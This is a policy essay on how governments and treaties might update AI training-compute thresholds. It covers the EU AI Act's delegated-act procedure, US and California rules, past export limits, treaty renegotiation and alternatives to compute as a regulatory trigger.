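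A more cautious version would raise the threshold only after the regulator had seen test results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written before GPT-5 appeared, proposes a threshold between the training compute of GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous capabilities, and the threshold would rise if they found none. The article leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long term, once dangerous capabilities begin to reach smaller models. Tying increases to test results would stop the threshold from rising past a known danger, but someone would have to judge the results, and the threshold would no longer change automatically.

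## The case for a fixed number that a regulator may change

If someone has to judge test results before the threshold can rise, lawmakers may not need a formula. They could write a number into the law and let a named authority change it. A formula uses only the figures its drafters chose in advance, but the authority could consider anything relevant, including how dangerous the latest models have turned out to be and how many of them its staff can examine.

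Some of the relevant evidence would be hard to put into any formula. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security practices in response. If the answers revealed serious incidents involving models just below the threshold, that would be a good reason to lower it, even if algorithms hadn't improved. Conversely, Erben and colleagues write that if tests consistently find little risk in models above the threshold, it is probably too low and the regulator should raise it.

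A regulator could also react to a single discovery. Erben and colleagues observe that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, whereas a formula with a constant yearly rate is based on steady progress. The regulator might also conclude that the threshold matters less than it did. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as techniques change. The Commission can respond by adding benchmarks and other indicators to the EU's test, which a formula that only updates the threshold cannot do.

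An authority that changes the threshold has to give reasons, which legislators, companies and courts can challenge. If the new number turns out to be wrong, the authority can change it again. Between changes, the number stays fixed, so developers can plan around it. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators avoid changing the rules during a training run except in an emergency. They also suggest publishing a range within which the regulator expects future thresholds to fall. The range wouldn't bind the regulator, but it would give developers some of the predictability of a formula.

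The case for a fixed number assumes that the regulator will update it. If the regulator leaves the number alone while algorithms improve, the standard loosens, whether intended or not.

### How the Commission can change the EU's number

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts let the Commission change or add to non-essential parts of a law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the provision as a statutory duty. But the Commission first decides what is necessary, and Article 51(3) sets no deadline. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission may choose when to adopt such measures if the law doesn't specify timing.

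A deadline would make the duty easier to enforce. Sweden sued the Commission for missing a deadline to adopt delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in 2015. The duty to update the AI threshold has no deadline, so a government that wanted to sue over it would first have to show that an update had become necessary.

*Article 97* requires the European Commission to consult experts chosen by each member state before it adopts a delegated act. According to a recital, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, should involve scientists, industry and civil society when it considers the threshold. The Commission normally publishes draft delegated acts for four weeks of public comment.

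The Commission then adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act alone, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. Neither can amend it, so one that wants a different number has to reject the act and wait for another. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can enter into force before the three months are up.

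Article 97 sets no time limit for the work before adoption. If consultation, translation and the formal decision take two months, the objection period three months and publication up to three weeks, a new number could realistically take effect five to six months after the Commission proposed it. Extending the objection period would raise that to eight to nine months. Parliament and the Council could cut the total to about three months by clearing the change early, but they are unlikely to hurry over a number that governments and companies dispute.

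Such delays matter when the Commission chooses the number. Erben and colleagues calculate that a threshold meant to last six months should allow for training runs to double in size, since they grow four- to fivefold a year. If the threshold also takes nearly six months to come into force, the Commission has to allow for about a year's growth. If the aim is to keep up with the frontier, a threshold that was right for the models on the market when officials began drafting would be four to five times too low by the end of its term.

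The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke it at any time, which stops the Commission from adopting further changes but leaves those already in force.

### Mistakes about individual models

The threshold doesn't have to be exactly right, because the Commission can correct some errors model by model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations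 for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

This works well for an unusual model, such as one that took a lot of compute to train but performs poorly. It is less suitable for correcting a threshold that is far too low. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models worldwide would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026. If only half of those models were on the European market and developers contested the classification of half of those, the Commission would have about 19 cases to decide. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that legislators didn't expect the Commission to exempt many models this way.

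If the threshold is too high, the Commission can designate models below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. Six months after designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

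A threshold that is too low puts the work on developers, who must notify the Commission and argue their case if they want to escape the heavier duties. If the threshold is too high, the Commission has to find the dangerous models without a notification from the developer. This favours a number that is somewhat too low over one that is somewhat too high, provided the Commission has enough staff to handle the arguments.

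Both remedies also depend on information that mostly comes from developers. In an open letter reported by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups note that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. A developer that undercounted its operations and stayed under the threshold would avoid the duties without having to argue against them.

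### Three years at 10^25

Negotiators agreed on the number late in the legislative process. Before the fifth round of talks in December 2023, they still had to reach a political deal on topics including the rules for general-purpose AI and the Commission's delegated powers, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2023).

Pressure to change the threshold began before the threshold applied to anyone. In a paper dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to review it urgently and update it by 2 August, when model developers' duties would take effect. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported the request in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). The Commission did not change the number by that date.

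By that summer, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

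In February 2026, the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the Act, which, according to LexisNexis, included a review of the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the items the Commission had set aside included the criteria for designating individual models. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described this as an early test of whether the EU could keep its AI rules current.

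The European Parliament and Council could have changed the number themselves in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended many parts of the Act, but they left Article 51 unchanged. They amended Article 97 to give the Commission new delegated powers over other matters. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, so a full legislative amendment took about eight months, roughly as long as a delegated act would take with an extended objection period.

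The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a new number since. The AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act, met on 18 November. Uuk's summary mentions a review of technological developments but no change to the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted a new threshold in December 2026, the objection period would normally run until March 2027.

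An update looks overdue by the European Commission's own standard. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describes updates as a way to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". Since the end of 2023, the largest known training run has grown from about five times the threshold to about fifty times.

The Commission's reasons for waiting are less clear. France and Germany wanted relief for their companies, which is a legitimate concern but weak evidence of what the models can do. Letting officials change the number encourages this kind of lobbying. But the governments that lobbied for a higher number didn't get it, so the European record is better evidence of inertia than of officials giving way to industry. Algorithmic progress is also a reason to lower the threshold, and an authority that hears good arguments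 for both raising and lowering it can easily leave it unchanged.

### Scheduled reviews and continuous assessment

Discretion might work better with a different procedure. Erben and colleagues compare linking the threshold directly to the largest runs with two procedures that leave it to officials, reviews at fixed intervals and continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

A review once or twice a year gives officials time to consult industry and scientists, examine evidence of harm and check their own workload. But developers know the date in advance and can schedule their releases and disclosures around it. And if a breakthrough appears a month after a yearly review, the threshold stays out of date for the eleven months until the next review, plus the time it takes to adopt a new one.

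A permanent body can respond as soon as the evidence changes. Erben and colleagues lean towards this option, mainly because it would build expertise that an occasional committee wouldn't have. The same staff would follow how developers use compute, learn how efficiency gains affect the threshold and keep in touch with regulators abroad. But the body would cost more, and developers might face new duties at short notice. Developers could also try to influence it by choosing when to reveal a new capability. Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum period between changes to provide some stability, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

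The recommendation is tentative, and the study's executive summary emphasizes reviews more. It recommends a review every six months, with continuous assessment in between and the option of an extra review if something important happens. At each review, officials would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how far algorithms have advanced. The Joint Research Centre published the study with a note that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

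European experience supports the version with fixed reviews. The EU already has most of what continuous assessment requires. The AI Office monitors the technology, the Scientific Panel advises it, and the AI Board hears regular updates. But nobody has to decide by a particular date whether the number is still right. A duty to publish a reasoned decision every six months, even if it changed nothing, would make inaction visible and give governments or companies a specific decision to challenge. It would require little work beyond the monitoring that the AI Office already does.

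### Whether the Commission could adopt a formula

The Commission could also use its discretion to adopt a formula, if the law allows it. Article 51(3) lets the Commission "amend the thresholds", which plainly includes replacing 10^25 with another number. The Commission could probably also adopt a schedule, such as 5×10^25 from 2027 and 2×10^26 from 2028. Parliament and the Council would see every number in the schedule before deciding whether to object. With a formula tied to a published index, they would approve a method without knowing the thresholds it would produce.

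The wording of Article 51 can reasonably be read to cover a formula. A threshold that moves by a published rule is still a threshold, and nothing in the article requires it to stay constant between delegated acts. The threshold is meant to reflect the state of the art, and a well-designed formula might achieve that better than occasional decisions. The word "amend" also supports this reading. In a 2016 case between Parliament and the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice distinguished a power to amend a law from a power to supplement it, and only the power to amend allows the Commission to alter what the legislators wrote.

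The difficulty comes from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets legislators delegate power over only the non-essential elements of a law, and requires them to define that power's objectives, content, scope and duration. The Court of Justice has treated choices as essential when they require political judgements that belong to the legislature. Parliament and the Council evidently regarded the number as non-essential, since they let the Commission change it. But choosing between a formula that holds capability constant and one that moves with the frontier means deciding what the threshold is for.

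A frontier-relative formula seems legally safer than a capability-constant one, because it fits the Act's comparison with the most advanced models. A capability-constant formula would cover models far behind them, which is hard to reconcile with that comparison.

Either formula would also weaken the controls in Article 97. The Commission has to amend the threshold "when necessary", which suggests a fresh judgement each time, but a formula would change the threshold without one. Parliament and the Council could object to the formula at the start but not to each later result. If they later revoked the Commission's power, the formula would still apply, because revocation doesn't affect delegated acts already in force. They would need new legislation to stop it, unless the delegated act contained an expiry date.

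Neither the Act nor the treaty mentions formulas of this kind, and no court has had to decide whether Article 51(3) permits one. The Commission could avoid the problem by using a formula only to calculate a proposed number each year, then adopting that number through the normal procedure. This would keep the procedure's controls and leave it to officials who wanted to depart from the formula to explain why, but it would add five or six months' delay each time.

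### Update clauses in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce even wider power. The Secretary had to define the technical conditions under which companies must report their models, and update them "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but Congress had no period in which to object. The figure of 10^26 was only a default until the department set its own conditions, which could have used something other than compute. In September 2024, the department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final. Basing the number on presidential authority allows quick changes, but it also lets a president end the whole scheme just as quickly.

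California's SB 53 leaves changes to the threshold to the legislature. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still describes models at the frontier. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it and how easily outsiders can check. This gives California the regular review that the EU lacks, but the number changes only if the legislature passes a new law and the governor signs it.

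An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations by regulation, with 10^26 remaining in place if it failed to do so. The agency couldn't have changed the $100 million, which would have risen automatically each year with California's consumer price index.

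Because a model had to meet both conditions, the $100 million cost limit could have raised the effective compute threshold without any decision by the agency. On the earlier assumption of $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the compute number would have determined which models the bill covered. If the price fell to $1, the same training would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill, and a developer could use up to about 1.4×10^26 operations before reaching the cost limit. The agency could have lowered the compute number to follow algorithmic progress, but the bill still would not have covered models that cost less than the limit. California already published the price index used to adjust the bill's dollar amounts, but no government published a comparable index of algorithmic progress, and the drafters left the compute number to officials.

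## The case for renegotiating the number between governments

A regulator can change a compute threshold for companies because the law obliges them to comply. No regulator has that authority over both the United States and China. If two rival states have agreed on a threshold, a new one binds them only if each has consented to the change itself or to a procedure for making changes.

Rival governments will care how a compute threshold is adjusted, because it divides power between them as well as limiting risk. A cap on training compute removes much of the advantage of owning more chips but leaves the advantage of having better algorithms. Suppose two states cap training at 10^24 operations and lower the cap each year by a formula based on fourfold algorithmic progress, but algorithms actually improve sixfold a year in one state and threefold in the other. After three years, the cap is 1.6×10^22.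 A model trained at the cap has an effective compute of 3.4×10^24 in the first state, more than three times what the treaty originally allowed. In the second state it has only 4.2×10^23, so that state can no longer train some models that were allowed when it signed.

A fixed cap would leave the same eightfold gap, but both states could still train stronger models each year. Neither government knows at signing which side of the gap it will be on. A government that accepts a permanent formula is betting on its own researchers for as long as the treaty lasts. If the number is renegotiated instead, that bet lasts only until the next round of talks.

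States sometimes agree in advance to be bound by decisions they vote against. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, a two-thirds majority can require deeper cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting such a rule for AI, which both regard as decisive for their security.

### When states prefer to renegotiate

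In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that an expiry date is often what makes a treaty commitment credible. She draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, more than half of which have a finite duration. Her book *The Continent of International Law* puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

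One of her examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could not have agreed on permanent shares, but each could accept a set of shares for a few years. The cooperation lasted much longer than any one agreement, and the members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the first agreement to 30.8 per cent under the last.

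Koremenos had earlier set out the theory in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her formal model, states don't know how an agreement will divide the gains, and they find out by living under it. The more uncertain the division, the more they benefit from a short agreement followed by renegotiation. But if outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, states learn little from experience and have less reason to renegotiate. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970 for 25 years. In 1995, after seeing how it worked, the parties extended it indefinitely.

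Compute thresholds easily meet the condition of uncertainty. Koremenos's coders rated uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change who gained from an agreement, or if nobody could tell how it would work in practice. Both are true here, since the lead in algorithms can shift and nobody knows what a model trained with 10^24 operations five years from now will be able to do.

It is less clear that states would learn enough. If a rival's models suddenly improve, the cause could be better algorithms, better data or a secret breach of the cap, and each would call for a different response. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states reopen investment treaties when they learn more about the legal and political consequences. A state that loses an expensive arbitration case learns much more than one that can't tell why its rival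 is ahead.

Koremenos notes that bargaining generally takes more time and effort as the number of parties grows. Two governments could revise the threshold every year or two, but a hundred would struggle to do so that often.

Her theory explains which terms states will accept, but those terms may not be safe. An unfair coffee quota cost a country some income until the next agreement. A compute cap that stayed too high for three years could let someone train a dangerous model, and no later agreement could undo that.

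### American limits on computer exports

The closest precedent for a treaty threshold is an export limit on fast computers. From the 1990s, the United States required a licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, and measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a September 1998 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that MTOPS measured a machine's theoretical speed, not how well it would run any particular program.

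In January 1996, President Clinton raised the general limit from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers by how much they worried American officials. The table shows the limits for the third tier, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Licence required above |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
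| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| By January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, or by about 70 per cent a year. Clinton also announced changes in July 1999 and February 2000, citing the rapid pace of change in the computer industry. The Register (2001) reported that another reason for the rise to 85,000 was that buyers could get such machines from other countries anyway.

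Congress tried to slow this down. A defence law of November 1997 required the president to justify each increase in a report covering whether other countries could supply computers of that speed, all the militarily significant uses for them, and what those uses would mean for American security. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling the third tier a computer above a certain speed, at first 2,000 MTOPS. If the Department of Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Increases in this notification level took effect about six months after the president announced them, while the August 2000 increase in the licensing limit took effect immediately.

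The reports to Congress were poor. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the first one, from July 1999, didn't fully meet the law's requirements. In May 2000, GAO testified that the administration had not clearly stated which security interests the limits were meant to protect. By then, buyers could get around the limits by linking many slower computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), published that December, noted that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Government experts and industry representatives told the auditors that MTOPS was "an outdated and invalid means" of deciding which computers needed a licence. Commerce's advisers had examined three alternative measures, but none would have solved the cluster problem.

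The Bush administration's increase to 190,000 in 2002 went much the same way. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, officials expected systems with 32 Intel Itanium processors to become widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis because the justification had focused on the availability of such computers.

In their 1995 study *Building on the Basics*, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had proposed a more principled method, which tied the limit to what governments could still control. A limit below the speed of computers that anyone could buy or assemble would burden exporters without keeping those computers from anyone. A higher limit made sense only if some important military uses still required faster machines. By the first of these standards, the 28,000 limit was already too low when Clinton announced it.

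In 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, following a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of supplier states that coordinate their export controls. The new measure counts floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives extra weight to processors designed for vector calculations. The old unit itself had failed, and a formula that raised the MTOPS limit each year would not have replaced it.

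The history is weaker evidence about treaties between rivals. The president raised the limits on his own authority, and China and Russia had no say because the limits restricted American sellers. Under a treaty, each state would have to restrict its own developers.

Computer speed was also easier to establish than the rate of algorithmic progress is. Anyone with the manufacturer's data sheet could work out a computer's MTOPS, so GAO and the White House disagreed only about what the speed meant for national security. No data sheet gives the rate of algorithmic progress, so states negotiating over a compute threshold would have to argue about the rate itself as well as its consequences.

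### How draft AI treaties would change their numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the most detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP and up to those limits would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

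The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council overseeing a technical body. The technical body could modify the compute thresholds, but either council member could veto its decisions. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it by consensus.

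The emergency power is useful against a sudden breakthrough, but if the director-general lowers the cap because of a new algorithm, either state can restore the old cap a month later by withholding its approval. The state whose researchers made the discovery would have the most reason to do so.

The draft does provide for the learning that Koremenos's theory requires. The technical body can test models that developers train within the limits and use the results to decide whether the numbers need to change. The council must also hold a review conference every three years. But the agreement is "of unlimited duration", so the thresholds stay in force even if a conference achieves nothing.

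Other proposals are less specific about who decides. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban training above one threshold and regulate it above a lower one. Under its draft clauses, both thresholds "shall initially be set" by compute, at 10^24 and 10^21 FLOP. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose regularly convening an expert panel to revise the limit. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests, and could adjust the number when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the EU's delegated acts as an example of doing this quickly, although the Commission's power to adopt them rests on treaties that the member states have already ratified.

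*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Over that long a period, how the compute cap is revised would matter more than where it starts. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would eventually allow about 3.5 billion times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

### Restricting algorithm research instead

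Scher and colleagues would therefore try to stop algorithms from improving. In the capability-constant formula, this means keeping g close to 1, so that a fixed compute threshold corresponds to roughly the same capability over time.

Scher and colleagues prefer this to a falling cap for several reasons. Their draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If algorithms improved threefold a year, this allowance would have to shrink just as fast to give the same protection, and would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which they consider morally undesirable even if possible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.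 An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap would cover it.

The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code.

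Verification would be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But they admit that some projects might need only a few people and commonly available hardware. Developers could also run experiments below 10^22 without approval, and an illegal discovery would weaken the cap without any visible breach. Inspections also risk revealing each country's methods to the other, because American and Chinese officials would both see the training code.

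The restrictions also can't undo progress made before the treaty takes effect. MIRI imagined a delay of one to two years. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a run of 10^24 operations after that delay would achieve as much as one of 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 at the time of drafting. This is one reason MIRI chose a cap below the training compute of many existing models. It describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 operations are not enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty begins.

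Restricting research is a serious option only for a treaty that already bans large training runs. A government that merely wants developers to report their models and take precautions, as California does, could hardly justify banning better algorithms to avoid updating a compute threshold.

### Deadlock and expiry dates

Renegotiation may fail. Scher and colleagues note that the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, despite review conferences every five years, and that the Outer Space Treaty has never been formally amended either. They consider the need for consensus a strength because it protects the caps from short-term pressure to relax them. But this holds only if the research restrictions work. If they don't, better algorithms weaken the caps without any amendment, and a state that benefits can block every proposal to tighten them.

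A review conference can end without a decision, so the usual answer is to give the threshold an expiry date, after which the parties need a new one. Expiry dates in the international coffee agreements forced members to bargain again in this way.

An expiry date helps only if the treaty also states what happens when talks fail. If the cap disappears, a state that wants no cap has an incentive to let the talks fail. If the old cap continues, the expiry date achieves nothing. A better default would be a lower cap. The parties could agree on a cap for two years, after which it would fall to a ninth of its level unless they agreed on something else. That reduction would match threefold algorithmic progress each year. A state that wanted a higher cap would then have to negotiate for it.

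A lower default favors any state that prefers a strict cap, since that state can gain by refusing to compromise. Any default would favor someone, but the parties can raise a cap that proves too strict, while they may not be able to recover from one that was too loose. The default is also a formula, but states would accept it for only one term at a time, so a government that had misjudged its position in algorithms could seek changes at the next round.

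The length of the term also matters. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the effective compute allowed by a fixed cap grows ninefold in two years and 27-fold in three, the interval between MIRI's review conferences. If they improve sixfold a year, it grows 36-fold in two years and 216-fold in three. The parties could allow for this growth by starting with a lower number, but they would have to begin each round of talks well before the old number expired.

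The default can't be too harsh either, because a state can leave. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models agreements that any party can abandon at any time, where one party is favoured but nobody knows at first which one. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement doesn't favour it. To discourage this, MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A state that had decided to race ahead might refuse to give up its clusters, and the other parties would then need sanctions or force to hold it to the agreement.

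## The case for replacing training compute as the trigger

Changing a compute threshold, whether by formula, regulator or treaty conference, helps only while training compute indicates what a model can do. Suppose two models each took 5×10^24 operations to train. One performs as expected for that much compute. The developer of the other added a short course of reinforcement learning and lets the model reason at length before it answers, so it performs like a model trained with ten times as much. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations would cover both models, and no threshold could cover only the stronger one, because both used the same amount of training compute.

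Lowering the threshold over time can account for algorithmic progress that helps every developer equally. But if the gains differ from model to model and barely show up in measured training compute, then training compute is the wrong trigger, however the threshold is adjusted.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes two abilities that regulators had while developers improved their models mainly through larger pre-training runs, and that they now stand to lose. Regulators could track the companies involved by their use of chips and energy, and could predict roughly how large an advance each run would bring.

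### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Reinforcement learning after pre-training can teach a model to work through problems in steps. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of R1's training compute on post-training, and the improvement in R1's reasoning was disproportionately large. They caution that this is a single example.

Post-training that makes up 20 per cent of a model's total compute adds only a quarter to the pre-training count. A developer who pre-trained a model with 7×10^24 operations would finish at 8.75×10^24, still below the EU's threshold. The model would reason much better than expected for its compute.

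In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report industry estimates that post-training's share of compute is 10 to 20 per cent, up from about 1 per cent when governments first introduced compute thresholds. That weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest post-training share Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 was about 14 per cent of pre-training compute, while R1's works out at 25 per cent. If the share keeps growing, a count that includes post-training will reflect more of the gain.

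### Compute spent on answering

Inference compute is what a model uses when it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reliably did better on many tasks when it had longer to think. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the training-compute threshold might become as powerful as those above it if it uses more inference compute. The paper reproduces results from ARC Prize, which tests AI on abstract puzzles. Scores in those results had not levelled off across a 10,000-fold range of compute.

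Extra thinking time doesn't help every model this much. Giving a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it, because the model's performance may plateau, and getting past that plateau takes substantial research. But even a small model can do well once developers have trained it to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared. They think training o3-mini probably took fewer than 10^26 operations, although OpenAI has not disclosed the figure.

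Counting inference compute as well would create new problems. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a single answer takes far less compute than training, while all of a popular model's answers together can take several orders of magnitude more. A count of all inference would mostly measure popularity. Whether a model exceeded a limit on each answer would depend on how someone used it, which the developer can't know before training.

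### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student needs fewer operations because it learns from the teacher's outputs, either alone or alongside ordinary text.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest models from major developers that could score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for guesses. Google's Flan UL2 took about 1.3×10^23 operations to train, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B took about 2.5×10^21, a 50-fold reduction.

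Minitron shows how distillation can distort the count of training compute. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and using the original as the teacher. Training the teacher on 8 trillion tokens took about 7×10^23 operations by the short formula, nearly 300 times the student's total. Some of the apparent 50-fold saving therefore comes from compute that Nvidia had already used to train the teacher.

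### What "cumulative" covers

The AI Act bases its threshold on the "cumulative" computation used for training, and a recital extends this to methods intended to improve a model "prior to deployment". Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on that model's current state. The table applies their test.

| Source of capability | Included in the cumulative total? |
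|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning before release | Yes |
| Search and self-play during the model's own training | Yes |
| Running a teacher to guide a particular student | Yes |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | No, although the recital includes it |
| Longer reasoning after release | No |
| Combining the answers of several models | No |

The test therefore counts the operations used in reinforcement learning but doesn't measure the disproportionate gain from them. It also misses most of the compute behind distillation and all of the compute used for reasoning when people later use the model. Unless the regulator asked about them, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave methods out of their detailed reports if those methods together used less than 20 per cent of training compute. R1's post-training used roughly that share.

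A broader definition would raise awkward questions, several of which Ball and Ramakrishnan list. Lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated operations count twice when a developer restarts a failed run from an earlier point, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning after release. They would also have to decide how to treat a model trained below the threshold using a more efficient design that a model above it discovered. Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would have an incentive to exploit the definitions.

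### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), published two months before OpenAI released o1. She questions whether bigger models are always better and whether risk changes at any particular amount of compute. She concludes that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She also thinks policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the American threshold of 10^26, so she sees it as based on beliefs about future models rather than evidence of harm from existing ones.

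The arrival of reasoning models soon supported her point that the relationship was changing. Her prediction that thresholds would fail to reduce risk is harder to judge, because the EU's duties did not apply until August 2025 and President Trump revoked the American order.

Hooker's criticism is compatible with keeping thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, suggests that policymakers consider thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other tests alongside or instead of compute.

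### Regulating companies by their research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

A company's budget includes pre-training, reinforcement learning, teacher models and failed experiments, so moving money among them would not exempt it from the law. The law could also cover risks that don't come from any particular model, such as a spy stealing an algorithmic secret. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

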